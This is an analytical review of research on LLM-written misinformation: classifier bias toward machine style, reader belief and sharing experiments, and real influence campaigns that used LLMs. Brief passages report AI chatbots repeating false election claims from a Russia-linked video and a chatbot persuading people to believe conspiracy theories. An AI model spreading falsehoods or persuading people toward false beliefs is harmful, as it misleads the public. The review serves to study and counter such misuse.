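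To test the effect of style alone, researchers could take claims that human fact-checkers had already rated and have a language model reword each one without changing its meaning. People would confirm that the original verdict still applied, and the classifier would get the same evidence for both versions. Testing the classifier on claims reworded by people as well would show whether any drop in accuracy came from machine style in particular.

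### Two closer tests of style

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* They took claims from scientific papers and asked 11 openly available models whether a table or figure supported each one. Each claim appeared once with the real evidence and once with evidence altered to contradict it, and a model got credit only if it was right both times. An LLM then reworded the claims in five ways, such as correcting the grammar or making the tone more cautious. In two further versions, it inserted a single word typical of LLM writing.

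Of the 77 combinations of model and rewording, only five changed this accuracy significantly, and one of those was an improvement. The largest drop was from 20.8% to 13.5%, in a model that was already poor at the task. The strongest model to show a significant drop fell from 61.0% to 55.7%. Both drops happened when the rewording made the claims more cautious.

A claim's wording affected the models' confidence. A cautious tone made all 11 models more likely to say that the evidence supported a claim, even when the evidence contradicted it. The shifts were mostly a few percentage points. They were too small to change many verdicts because the models usually gave the same answer each time. Wu and colleagues warn that wording might matter more in borderline cases.

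Some of this shift is reasonable. "Roughly 30%" is true of more figures than "30%", so a cautious claim may deserve to be rated as better supported. The shift remained after the researchers removed rewordings that hedged a number or comparison, but even people find it hard to separate style from meaning. Four researchers judged that 82% of a sample of rewordings kept the original meaning, and they often disagreed about which ones did not.

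The results differ sharply when a model has no evidence. In *Can LLMs identify the Disinformation they create?*, Nichani, Siddiqui and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B reword posts about COVID-19. The researchers reviewed the reworded posts and selected 400 true and 400 false ones with no new factual errors. The same two models then judged these posts from the text alone.

Gemini's F1 score for detecting false posts fell from 0.65 on the human-written versions to between 0.37 and 0.54 on the reworded ones. These scores and its accuracy imply that it caught about half of the human-written false posts but only about a quarter to two fifths of the reworded ones. It also accepted nearly all the true posts, so rewording made it more likely to label any post true. Llama's F1 score fell from 0.44 to between 0.19 and 0.32. Rewriting the posts in a calm, serious style lowered the scores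 more than plain paraphrasing did.

These two studies suggest that style matters most when a system has no evidence to check a claim against. They aren't directly comparable, because Nichani and colleagues used older models and social media posts. Giving the same models the same posts with and without evidence would test this explanation directly. Wu and colleagues used only prompted models, so their results on scientific claims provide little evidence about fine-tuned classifiers.

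### Detectors that flag too much machine text

*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reports the opposite error, in which detectors tended to label LLM-written content as fake. It suggests that the detectors had learned to treat linguistic features peculiar to LLM text as signs of fake news.

Both errors can come from the same kind of learning, because the direction depends on which texts the classifier saw in training.

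| False texts in training | True texts in training | What the classifier may learn | Likely error on machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry or casual, by people | Calm, by journalists | A calm style means true | Accepts false claims |
| By LLMs | By people | Machine style means false | Flags accurate claims |
| By people and LLMs | By people and LLMs | Authorship is no guide to truth | Depends on other cues |

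A researcher who wants a detector to catch machine-written fake news can easily make the mistake of adding thousands of LLM-written false articles to the training data while leaving the true articles as they were. The detector would then score well on false machine-written text without having learned anything about whether it was false.

The Portuguese classifier made both errors more often on articles by LLMs than on articles by people: it missed far more of the false ones and wrongly flagged slightly more of the true ones. A test that contains only false machine text, like Zhou's, is therefore incomplete, because a detector that called every machine-written text false would get a perfect score.

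### Claims that are hard to check

Even a system that ignores style needs checkable claims, and machine-written misinformation does not always contain them. *Beyond Belief* counted vague phrases in LLM-written misinformation, including unnamed sources ("some experts", "local officials") and loose dates ("in recent months"). A fact-checker who reads that experts have recently raised concerns about a vaccine doesn't know whom to ask or which month to search. The sentence may also be true, since some expert has probably raised a concern.

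Two people audited 150 articles from the same study's main collection. The articles had come from requests for misleading stories, and another model had accepted them as credible and likely to spread. The auditors rated 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false. They often disagreed about whether an article was true or unverifiable, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, a detector that called these articles true would usually have been right, but a researcher who assumed that every requested falsehood was false would have counted its answers as mistakes.

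*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different obstacle, based on 5,880 outputs from seven LLMs, some invented from a topic and others produced by distorting a real article. The invented articles often named real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, alongside made-up experts and contacts. A reader can confirm that the institution exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that the expert or the statement is made up.

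These articles contained many specific claims, which seems to contradict the finding about vague phrases. The difference probably comes from the instructions. Huang and colleagues required each output to include a source, a contact, a date and a central claim, while *Beyond Belief* asked for a short narrative. Neither study can show that LLMs are vaguer than people or that their claims are harder to check, because *Beyond Belief* counted vague phrases only in LLM-written text and Huang and colleagues had no human-written misinformation for comparison.

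An automated fact-checker with web search found support for about 96% of the claims in the real articles. For the distorted versions, it found support for 25% to 83%, depending on how the researchers had prompted the models. Because a distorted article can contain many accurate claims, a single label of "true" or "false" describes it poorly, and the checker has to assess each claim separately.

Checking a machine-written article cost 17.9 US cents on average, about 12 times the 1.4 cents it cost to generate. Huang and colleagues emphasise a range of 3 to 169 times, but the top of that range mostly reflects how cheaply one model writes. Its articles cost only 0.13 cents to generate, while checking them cost 21.6 cents, not much more than the average. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how difficult the claims are to check. It also doesn't account for the savings when one check covers every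 copy of a claim.

### Possible remedies

One remedy, recommended by Rodrigues and colleagues, is more varied training data. It should include both true and false articles by LLMs, or the classifier may learn to treat machine writing as a sign of falsehood. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* reports that training on real news paraphrased by an LLM reduced the bias and improved detection of both human-written and machine-written fake news. This is probably the easiest fix for an existing classifier. But it removes only the shortcuts that the new data covers, so the bias could return if a newer LLM writes in a different style.

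Another approach is to keep the classifier from using style. Wan and colleagues had an LLM paraphrase, summarise or neutralise every text before training and testing, to remove the original style as a clue. The table shows how much of BERT's accuracy this restored in tests with different shortcuts. Without any shortcut, BERT scored 78.1%.

| Shortcut in the training data | No remedy | Best remedy |
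|---|---|---|
| General LLM rewriting | 17.3% | 44.1% (summary) |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 40.0% (summary) |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% (paraphrase) |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% (paraphrase) |

The gains are large, but none restores normal accuracy. General rewriting, the closest of these to ordinary LLM use, was among the hardest to correct. Rewriting that imitated an author's age or gender had barely affected BERT, and the remedy lowered its accuracy on those texts by about one to four percentage points. The researchers suggest that rewriting can slightly change how true a text is.

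Such training is also limited because removing misleading style cues doesn't give a classifier a way to tell whether a claim is true. The wording of "The bridge opened in 1962" doesn't show whether the date is right, so the classifier must either have learned the date in training or look it up.

Checking claims against retrieved evidence is therefore the most promising remedy. Such a system splits an article into claims, searches for relevant sources, compares each claim with them and gives a verdict. The result for scientific claims suggests that the comparison step can tolerate changes in style quite well. For vague claims, the system also needs a "not enough evidence" verdict, which the three labels in the persona study did not include.

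The search step is more fragile. *Fact or Facsimile?* (2025) tested two models that rank possible answers by how well they match a question. The researchers took questions the models had answered correctly and reworded the right answer to look as unlike the question as possible. Accuracy on those questions fell to around 30%. The models relied heavily on similar wording, so a system built on them might retrieve a false statement that resembles the claim and overlook a true one that doesn't. The test was deliberately difficult and covered only two models, and searching several times with different wording might reduce the problem.

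Cost limits how widely anyone can use retrieval. Checking one article costs 17.9 cents, so checking a million would cost about $180,000. Web searches make up almost two thirds of that, so cheaper language models alone wouldn't solve the problem. A platform would probably use a cheap classifier to choose which articles to check, but that classifier could also be misled by style. If it has learned that calm writing is usually true, it may never send a calm false article for checking. Fully checking a random sample of the articles it doesn't select would show roughly how many false ones it misses.

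## What the differences mean for misuse

A calm, wordy false claim may get past a classifier, but it does little harm if nobody believes or shares it. An LLM helps somebody spread misinformation if readers believe or share its versions more often than human-written ones, or if it makes false text cheaper to produce and easier to adapt to different audiences. Researchers have tested belief and sharing by showing people false items written by humans and by LLMs without telling them which were which.

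### Do readers believe machine-written falsehoods more?

The best-known test is Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani's *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023). It used 220 tweets on 11 topics such as vaccines, climate change and evolution. Twitter users wrote half of the tweets and GPT-3 wrote the other half, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false tweets. The 697 participants recognised 92% of the human-written false tweets as false, compared with 89% of GPT-3's.

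GPT-3's advantage over human writers was much larger when its tweets were true. Participants recognised 84% of its accurate tweets as accurate, but only 72% of the human ones. Overall, they made fewer mistakes about GPT-3's tweets than about people's (13% against 18%). This looks more like a general tendency to accept what the model wrote than a particular ability to deceive.

The three-point difference for false tweets is statistically significant (p = 0.0032), but the test allows only for chance differences between participants, not between tweets. There were 55 false tweets from each source, so two unusually plausible ones by GPT-3 would be enough to account for the gap if everybody had accepted them.

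In 2024, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha found a difference in the other direction. According to The Decoder's *Users can't tell the difference between AI-generated and human fake news*, 988 people rated 20 false items about COVID-19, some taken from fact-checking sites and some written by GPT-4, and judged the GPT-4 items slightly less accurate than the human ones.

The two experiments may disagree because their human texts came from different sources. Claims on a fact-checking site have usually spread widely enough for a fact-checker to notice them, so they are probably more believable than the average falsehood. GPT-4's items had not been filtered this way. Spitale and colleagues found their human tweets by searching Twitter, which can turn up false tweets that convinced nobody.

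*Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) reports the largest experiment. About 27,000 people in 27 European countries rated eight headlines about the war between Russia and Ukraine on a four-point scale, where higher scores meant they seemed more real. On average, AI-generated headlines scored only 0.06 points higher than human-written ones, while true headlines scored 0.45 points higher than false ones.

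| False items | Readers | Belief: by people | Belief: by AI | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on science and health | 697 | 8% accepted | 11% accepted | Not measured |
| COVID-19 items | 988 | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | About 12% for both |
| War headlines | About 27,000 | 2.12 out of 4 | 2.17 out of 4 | 1.75 (people) and 1.78 (AI) out of 4 |

The AI figures in the last row follow from the published averages for all AI headlines and for the true ones. The result was similar across countries, including those bordering Russia or Ukraine. But each average for false headlines comes from only two headlines, so the experiment provides much more evidence about European readers than about machine writing. The items also included images, which may have affected how real they seemed.

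Researchers in Oslo report a clearer advantage for AI. In *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, Jære describes a test in which Americans rated disinformation written by people and by AI without knowing the source. The participants found the AI texts more credible and more informative, and significantly more of them wanted to keep reading them. The AI texts did not score highly on emotional appeal, which surprised Silje Susanne Alvestad, the linguist who described the results. Jære gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences, so it is hard to weigh this result against the others.

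In an earlier experiment on whether propaganda changed readers' opinions, GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as six real ones from covert foreign campaigns, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). *The Disinformation Machine* (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that, with some human steering, machine-written propaganda became more effective than human-written propaganda. A propagandist would presumably also discard weak drafts, so experiments that use a model's unselected output may understate what a person and a model can do together.

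These experiments suggest that readers believe false text by LLMs about as often as false text by people. The differences are small, and their direction depends on which texts are used. This is still worrying, because a model only has to match human writers to be useful to someone who would otherwise have to pay them.

### LLMs and people as persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and produced 12 separate results. Most concerned politics or health, and only one tested propaganda.

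The combined difference was a Hedges' g of 0.02 in favour of LLMs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so if opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, LLMs would be ahead by half a point, and an advantage of more than about two points would be unlikely.

Results can differ between situations even when their average is near zero. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between the results reflects such differences and not chance. In a model that allowed for several factors at once, LLMs did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than with single messages. That model estimated six values from 12 results, so it could easily have fitted noise, as the researchers acknowledge. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of how many results came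 from conversations.

The newest model in the seven studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, and five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. So the meta-analysis can't rule out an advantage for models from late 2026.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested conversations about false beliefs more directly. Participants rated their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot, and again after a debriefing. The main result was that the chatbot could persuade people to believe the theory. Unlike a false article, a chatbot can ask what somebody doubts and respond to it, so conversation is a separate risk from the style differences measured in articles, claims and posts.

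### Do the style differences explain what readers believe?

Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 informs people better because its text is easier to read and understand. They did not calculate readability, and most of the comparisons described earlier scored machine text as harder to read. Their participants did judge GPT-3's false tweets faster, in 19.9 seconds on average compared with 23.3 for human-written ones. Tweet length did not explain the difference, so something else about the wording may have made GPT-3's tweets easier to judge.

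Spitale has since told Fast Company Middle East that he suspected another explanation, structure, because AI tends to arrange a tweet's argument in much the same way whether the tweet is true or false. That would fit the uniformity found in other machine-generated text. A predictable structure could make a tweet quick to read even if its words are long, but nobody has tested this on these tweets.

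A recent experiment on ordinary LinkedIn posts casts some doubt on clarity as an explanation. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) predicted that people would trust AI-altered posts more because they were more clearly written. Participants did not trust them more, and could barely tell them from the originals. Perhaps the alterations were too slight to matter. In the argument study, too, Claude's text was harder to read than human-written text but equally persuasive, so grade level seems a poor guide to whether readers accept a claim.

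Emotion doesn't explain the Oslo result either, since readers rated the AI texts as more credible without finding them especially emotional. In a related text analysis, *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues asked five models to write more persuasive versions of 19 human-written propaganda articles. On average, every model used more persuasion techniques than the original writers, particularly loaded language, most of it negative. The new versions were slightly shorter on average (about 442 words against 465), so length doesn't explain the increase. These findings make it more puzzling that the Oslo readers didn't find the AI texts especially emotional.

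Jære does not say whether the people in the reader test saw these articles. If they did, counting loaded words may overstate their effect on readers. The analysis is also preliminary, because only one researcher had labelled the techniques.

References to authority may explain more. They were common in the AI texts in both Oslo projects, and Jære cites phrases such as "according to researchers". A reader may take such a phrase as a sign of careful sourcing even though it names nobody. That would be consistent with the high ratings for credibility and information and the unremarkable ratings for emotion. The AI texts also tended to end with an appeal to values, such as the need for greater fairness or public trust, which resembles the abstract moral language in Claude's arguments. But the researchers did not test whether either feature caused the higher ratings.

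*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a cause. The researchers had a model write 2,000 false claims, some with no guidance and some with knowledge of the persuasion strategies common in real misinformation. The guidance raised average believability from 2.68 to 2.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.13 for false or disputed claims that had really circulated about the same events. But the readers were simulated by another language model, because the researchers did not think it appropriate to show people so much deliberately persuasive false content.

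Guo and colleagues also briefed some of 749 American adults on these strategies and reminded them that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. Compared with people who weren't briefed, the briefed participants rated machine-written false claims 0.23 points less believable, while their belief in true claims stayed the same. This is weak evidence that persuasive wording had made the false claims more believable. The main measure, the gap between belief in true and false claims, did not widen significantly overall, but it widened by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics.

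A proper test would vary one feature at a time. Researchers could take a harmless false claim, such as one about how ducks sleep, and write versions that differ only in grade level, anger or moral language. They would randomly assign readers to groups, have each group rate one version, and correct the claim afterwards. They would use many claims so that the result didn't depend on a few odd ones. Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to say that LLMs write differently and that readers sometimes rate their text more highly, but not that the differences in writing cause the higher ratings.

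### Do people share them more?

When researchers ask people what they would share, it makes almost no difference whether a human or an LLM wrote the item. About 12% of participants in the COVID-19 experiment were willing to share the false items in either case. In the European study, willingness to share false headlines differed by about 0.03 points on a four-point scale. Stefkovics and Gere caution that stated intentions are not the same as real sharing, which also depends on how platforms select what to show.

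Seeing the same message in many forms may have a stronger effect. Campaigns have long posted identical messages from different accounts, which looks suspicious once noticed. *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that used copied messages from real campaigns and versions reworded by an LLM.

Compared with a control group, people who saw the reworded messages thought more people agreed with the false claims and were more willing to share the messages. Among Republicans, belief in the claims also rose. Identical copies did not have the same effects. However, the reported comparisons are with the control group, so they don't establish how much better rewording works than copying.

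This is one of the few experiments in which a style difference, here the variation in wording between messages, has an obvious connection to misuse. Such variation does not help a false claim that a reader sees only once, but it can make one author posting from fifty accounts look like many people. The grade levels and sentiment scores of individual texts would not reveal this effect.

Evidence about real sharing comes mainly from Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. They studied 82,076 misleading posts on X that had a Community Note, a correction that users write and other users rate as helpful. They used a language model to analyze the notes and identified 6,024 of the posts as containing AI-generated content.

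| | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 12.4% | 10.1% |
| Negative sentiment | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| No image, video or GIF attached | 12.6% | 30.2% |

The AI-generated posts also spread further. Drolsbach and colleagues found that these posts received 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views after controlling for topic, sentiment, media type, number of followers and several other factors. The raw difference in likes was 48%, so those factors accounted for well over half of it.

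Most of the AI content was images and video (fourth row of the table), which greatly limits what the study shows about writing. Only about 760 of the 6,024 AI-generated posts had no attached media, and the paper's example of such a post links to media elsewhere. The sentiment and believability labels are also based partly on the pictures, and they come from a language model whose input identified the posts as misleading.

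The study probably missed most of the misinformation written by LLMs. It counts a post as AI-generated only if a note mentions AI, and people who write notes can recognise a fake photograph much more easily than machine-written prose. A false post written by an LLM in ordinary language would usually end up in the comparison group. The results are useful evidence about fake images on X, but they can't show whether machine-written text spreads faster.

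The findings show that people can share posts without believing them. The AI-generated posts received lower believability scores from the model, yet people liked and reposted them more. Many of these posts were about entertainment, and users may have shared some as jokes or curiosities. Share counts are therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they believe.

### What happened when real campaigns used LLMs

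The clearest case is DC Weekly, a website in a Russian-backed campaign that posed as an American news outlet. Morgan Wack and colleagues analysed nearly 23,000 of its articles from April to November 2023 (reported in Dolan, 2025, *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*). At first the site mostly copied articles from far-right and state-run outlets. From about 20 September, it used an LLM to rewrite them.

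Daily output more than doubled, and the variety of topics nearly doubled as the site drew on more outlets and covered subjects such as crime and gun violence. The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles from either before or after the change. All the articles were about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the wider choice of topics could not affect the comparison. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with an article or how credible they found the site.

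With about 440 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation, so persuasiveness may have risen or fallen slightly. Wack also warns that the operators may have made other changes at the same time and that one campaign may not represent the rest.

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, with 2,385 articles by journalists. All the articles date from December 2024 to December 2025.

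The propaganda was vaguer, more subjective and more negative than the press. It tended to become more negative towards the end of an article, as if the writer were turning a news event into a warning. About 11% of its sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the press. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the press articles.

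This does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which LLMs wrote more positively than people, because the comparison here is between propaganda and reliable news. It is closer to the 2022 fingerprint study than to a comparison of human and machine falsehoods. An earlier collection of propaganda that the French authorities had identified in 2023 also cited few sources. Icard and colleagues found evidence that the operators had asked for some of the slant, so the negative tone may reflect what the operators wanted more than how an LLM writes by default. A model that writes calmly in experiments may therefore not do so when used for propaganda.

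The operators also carelessly left traces of the generation process in articles on 50 of the 84 sites, and similar traces had helped to date the change at DC Weekly. According to The Decoder, people in an early set of operations that OpenAI exposed had accidentally posted messages from the AI system itself. Such mistakes are far stronger evidence of machine authorship than a grade level or a sentiment score, though more careful operators would avoid them.

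Threat reports from 2026 show that campaigns ask LLMs for more than articles and posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably based in China, that also asked for help automating their work across social media platforms and editing internal reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. A reader who trusts an apparent expert may pay little attention to the article's style.

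Machine writing does not seem to explain these campaigns' reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concluded that engagement with posts depended more on the popularity of the accounts than on the use of AI-generated content. None of the operations in the early set had scored above the second of six levels on a scale of impact. OpenAI can see what its users ask for, which outside researchers usually cannot. But it sees only the campaigns it catches on its own models, and it has a commercial interest in how dangerous those models appear.

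A campaign may also succeed without changing anybody's mind. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who also worked on the DC Weekly study. Warren and Linvill's new research follows false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. On this view, Russian operations mostly try to influence what people talk about. Experiments that measure only belief would miss that effect, and so would most comparisons of writing style.

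### More convincing text or more of it?

One view of the danger is that LLMs write more convincing falsehoods. The Oslo ratings and the results for GPT-3's tweets support it to some extent. The other view is that the text only has to be good enough, because the real advantages are volume, low cost and the ability to adapt a message to each audience. A simple formula helps to compare them:

> people misled = people reached × share of them who believe the claim

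In Spitale and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 raised the share of people who believed a false tweet from 8% to 11%, which would multiply the number misled by about 1.4. The COVID-19 experiment implies a multiplier slightly below 1. DC Weekly more than doubled its output with no clear change in persuasiveness, which could at least double the number misled, but only if each extra article reached as many new readers as the earlier ones had.

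That condition is probably unrealistic. Readers have limited time, and a second article on an obscure website may take attention from the first. Dolan reports how many articles the site published but not how many people read them. The evidence that LLMs increase the volume of misinformation is therefore strong, but the evidence that the added volume increases harm is much weaker.

Misinformation has become cheaper to produce. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* that Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height during the 2016 US election. An LLM could write 1,000 articles for $14 at the 1.4 cents per article that Huang and colleagues measured.

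The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the agency's staff also made memes and ran fake personas and Facebook groups. They spread their material through 470 pages, accounts and groups, reaching an estimated 126 million Facebook users. An LLM can write posts for such a network but can't supply an audience that trusts the network. OpenAI called a Chinese operation "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" even though its user had turned to ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

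Williams and colleagues also ran experiments in which 2,340 people tried to identify election disinformation written by 13 models. For almost all the models released since 2022, participants failed to recognise the machine text more than half the time. Text from two models passed as human more often than human-written text did. These results don't show that anybody believed the posts, but they support the argument from volume, since a flood of posts works better if nobody realises that one operator is behind them.

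Experts tend to agree on how AI helps produce misinformation and to be less sure about its effects. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, argues that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, though it remains unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion. *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) also describes the evidence on impact as mixed.

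For articles and posts, present evidence supports concern about high volume and low cost more than concern about persuasiveness. The experiments with readers make a large advantage in persuasiveness unlikely, at least for the models they tested, whereas DC Weekly's growth in output is well documented. The two concerns overlap, because rewording one message for many accounts is cheap and may also persuade people by creating a false impression of agreement.

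Chatbots could also make misinformation more credible by repeating it. Shortly before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a candidate for the Senate in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* argues that this can give a campaign more credibility than any social media post. People who ask a chatbot about a rumour may never see the original wording, so its readability and tone would matter only if they affected the chatbot's answer.

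### Does moral tailoring work on real readers?

The persona study showed that a model changes its moral language when it takes on a different political role. Somebody could use this to give each audience a version of a false claim that appeals to its values. Chong and colleagues did not test whether such versions would persuade more people.

Research on tailoring in general is mixed on whether it makes messages more persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues cite earlier work in which messages matched to people's personality or moral values were more persuasive, and some evidence that LLMs can achieve this with very little information about the reader. But Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 used data about individual readers to write political messages for them. Those messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than messages written for everybody.

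Only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis personalised its messages. It had GPT-4 debate political questions with people, so it did not specifically test false claims or moral framing. None of the reader experiments described here compared a false claim matched to readers' moral concerns with a mismatched or neutral version of the same claim. LLMs can tailor misinformation to readers' moral concerns, but nobody in this literature has shown that this works.

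Tailoring misinformation to readers' moral concerns might work less well than people fear. Models tend to exaggerate how far the parties differ in these concerns, so a version written for Republicans may fit a stereotype better than it fits actual Republican readers. A campaign also needs to know something about its readers and get the right version to each of them. But a tailored message costs hardly more than a generic one, so even a small gain could make it worthwhile.

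Campaigns may use AI for planning and targeting before there is clear evidence of how well it works. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) reported in October that US officials and researchers feared foreign operators would use AI to plan campaigns aimed at the midterms, although it was unclear whether they were doing so. Senator Mark Warner warned that the tools can help these operators identify audiences to target.

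Researchers could test moral tailoring by asking people to fill in a moral foundations questionnaire. Each person would then read harmless false claims in a version that matched their strongest moral concern, one that matched their weakest, or one without moral language. All three versions would need the same length and factual content, and the researchers would correct the claims at the end. If people believed the matched versions more, that would link the measured differences in moral language to misuse. If they believed all three equally, a model's ability to vary its moral language would matter much less than its ability to produce text cheaply.
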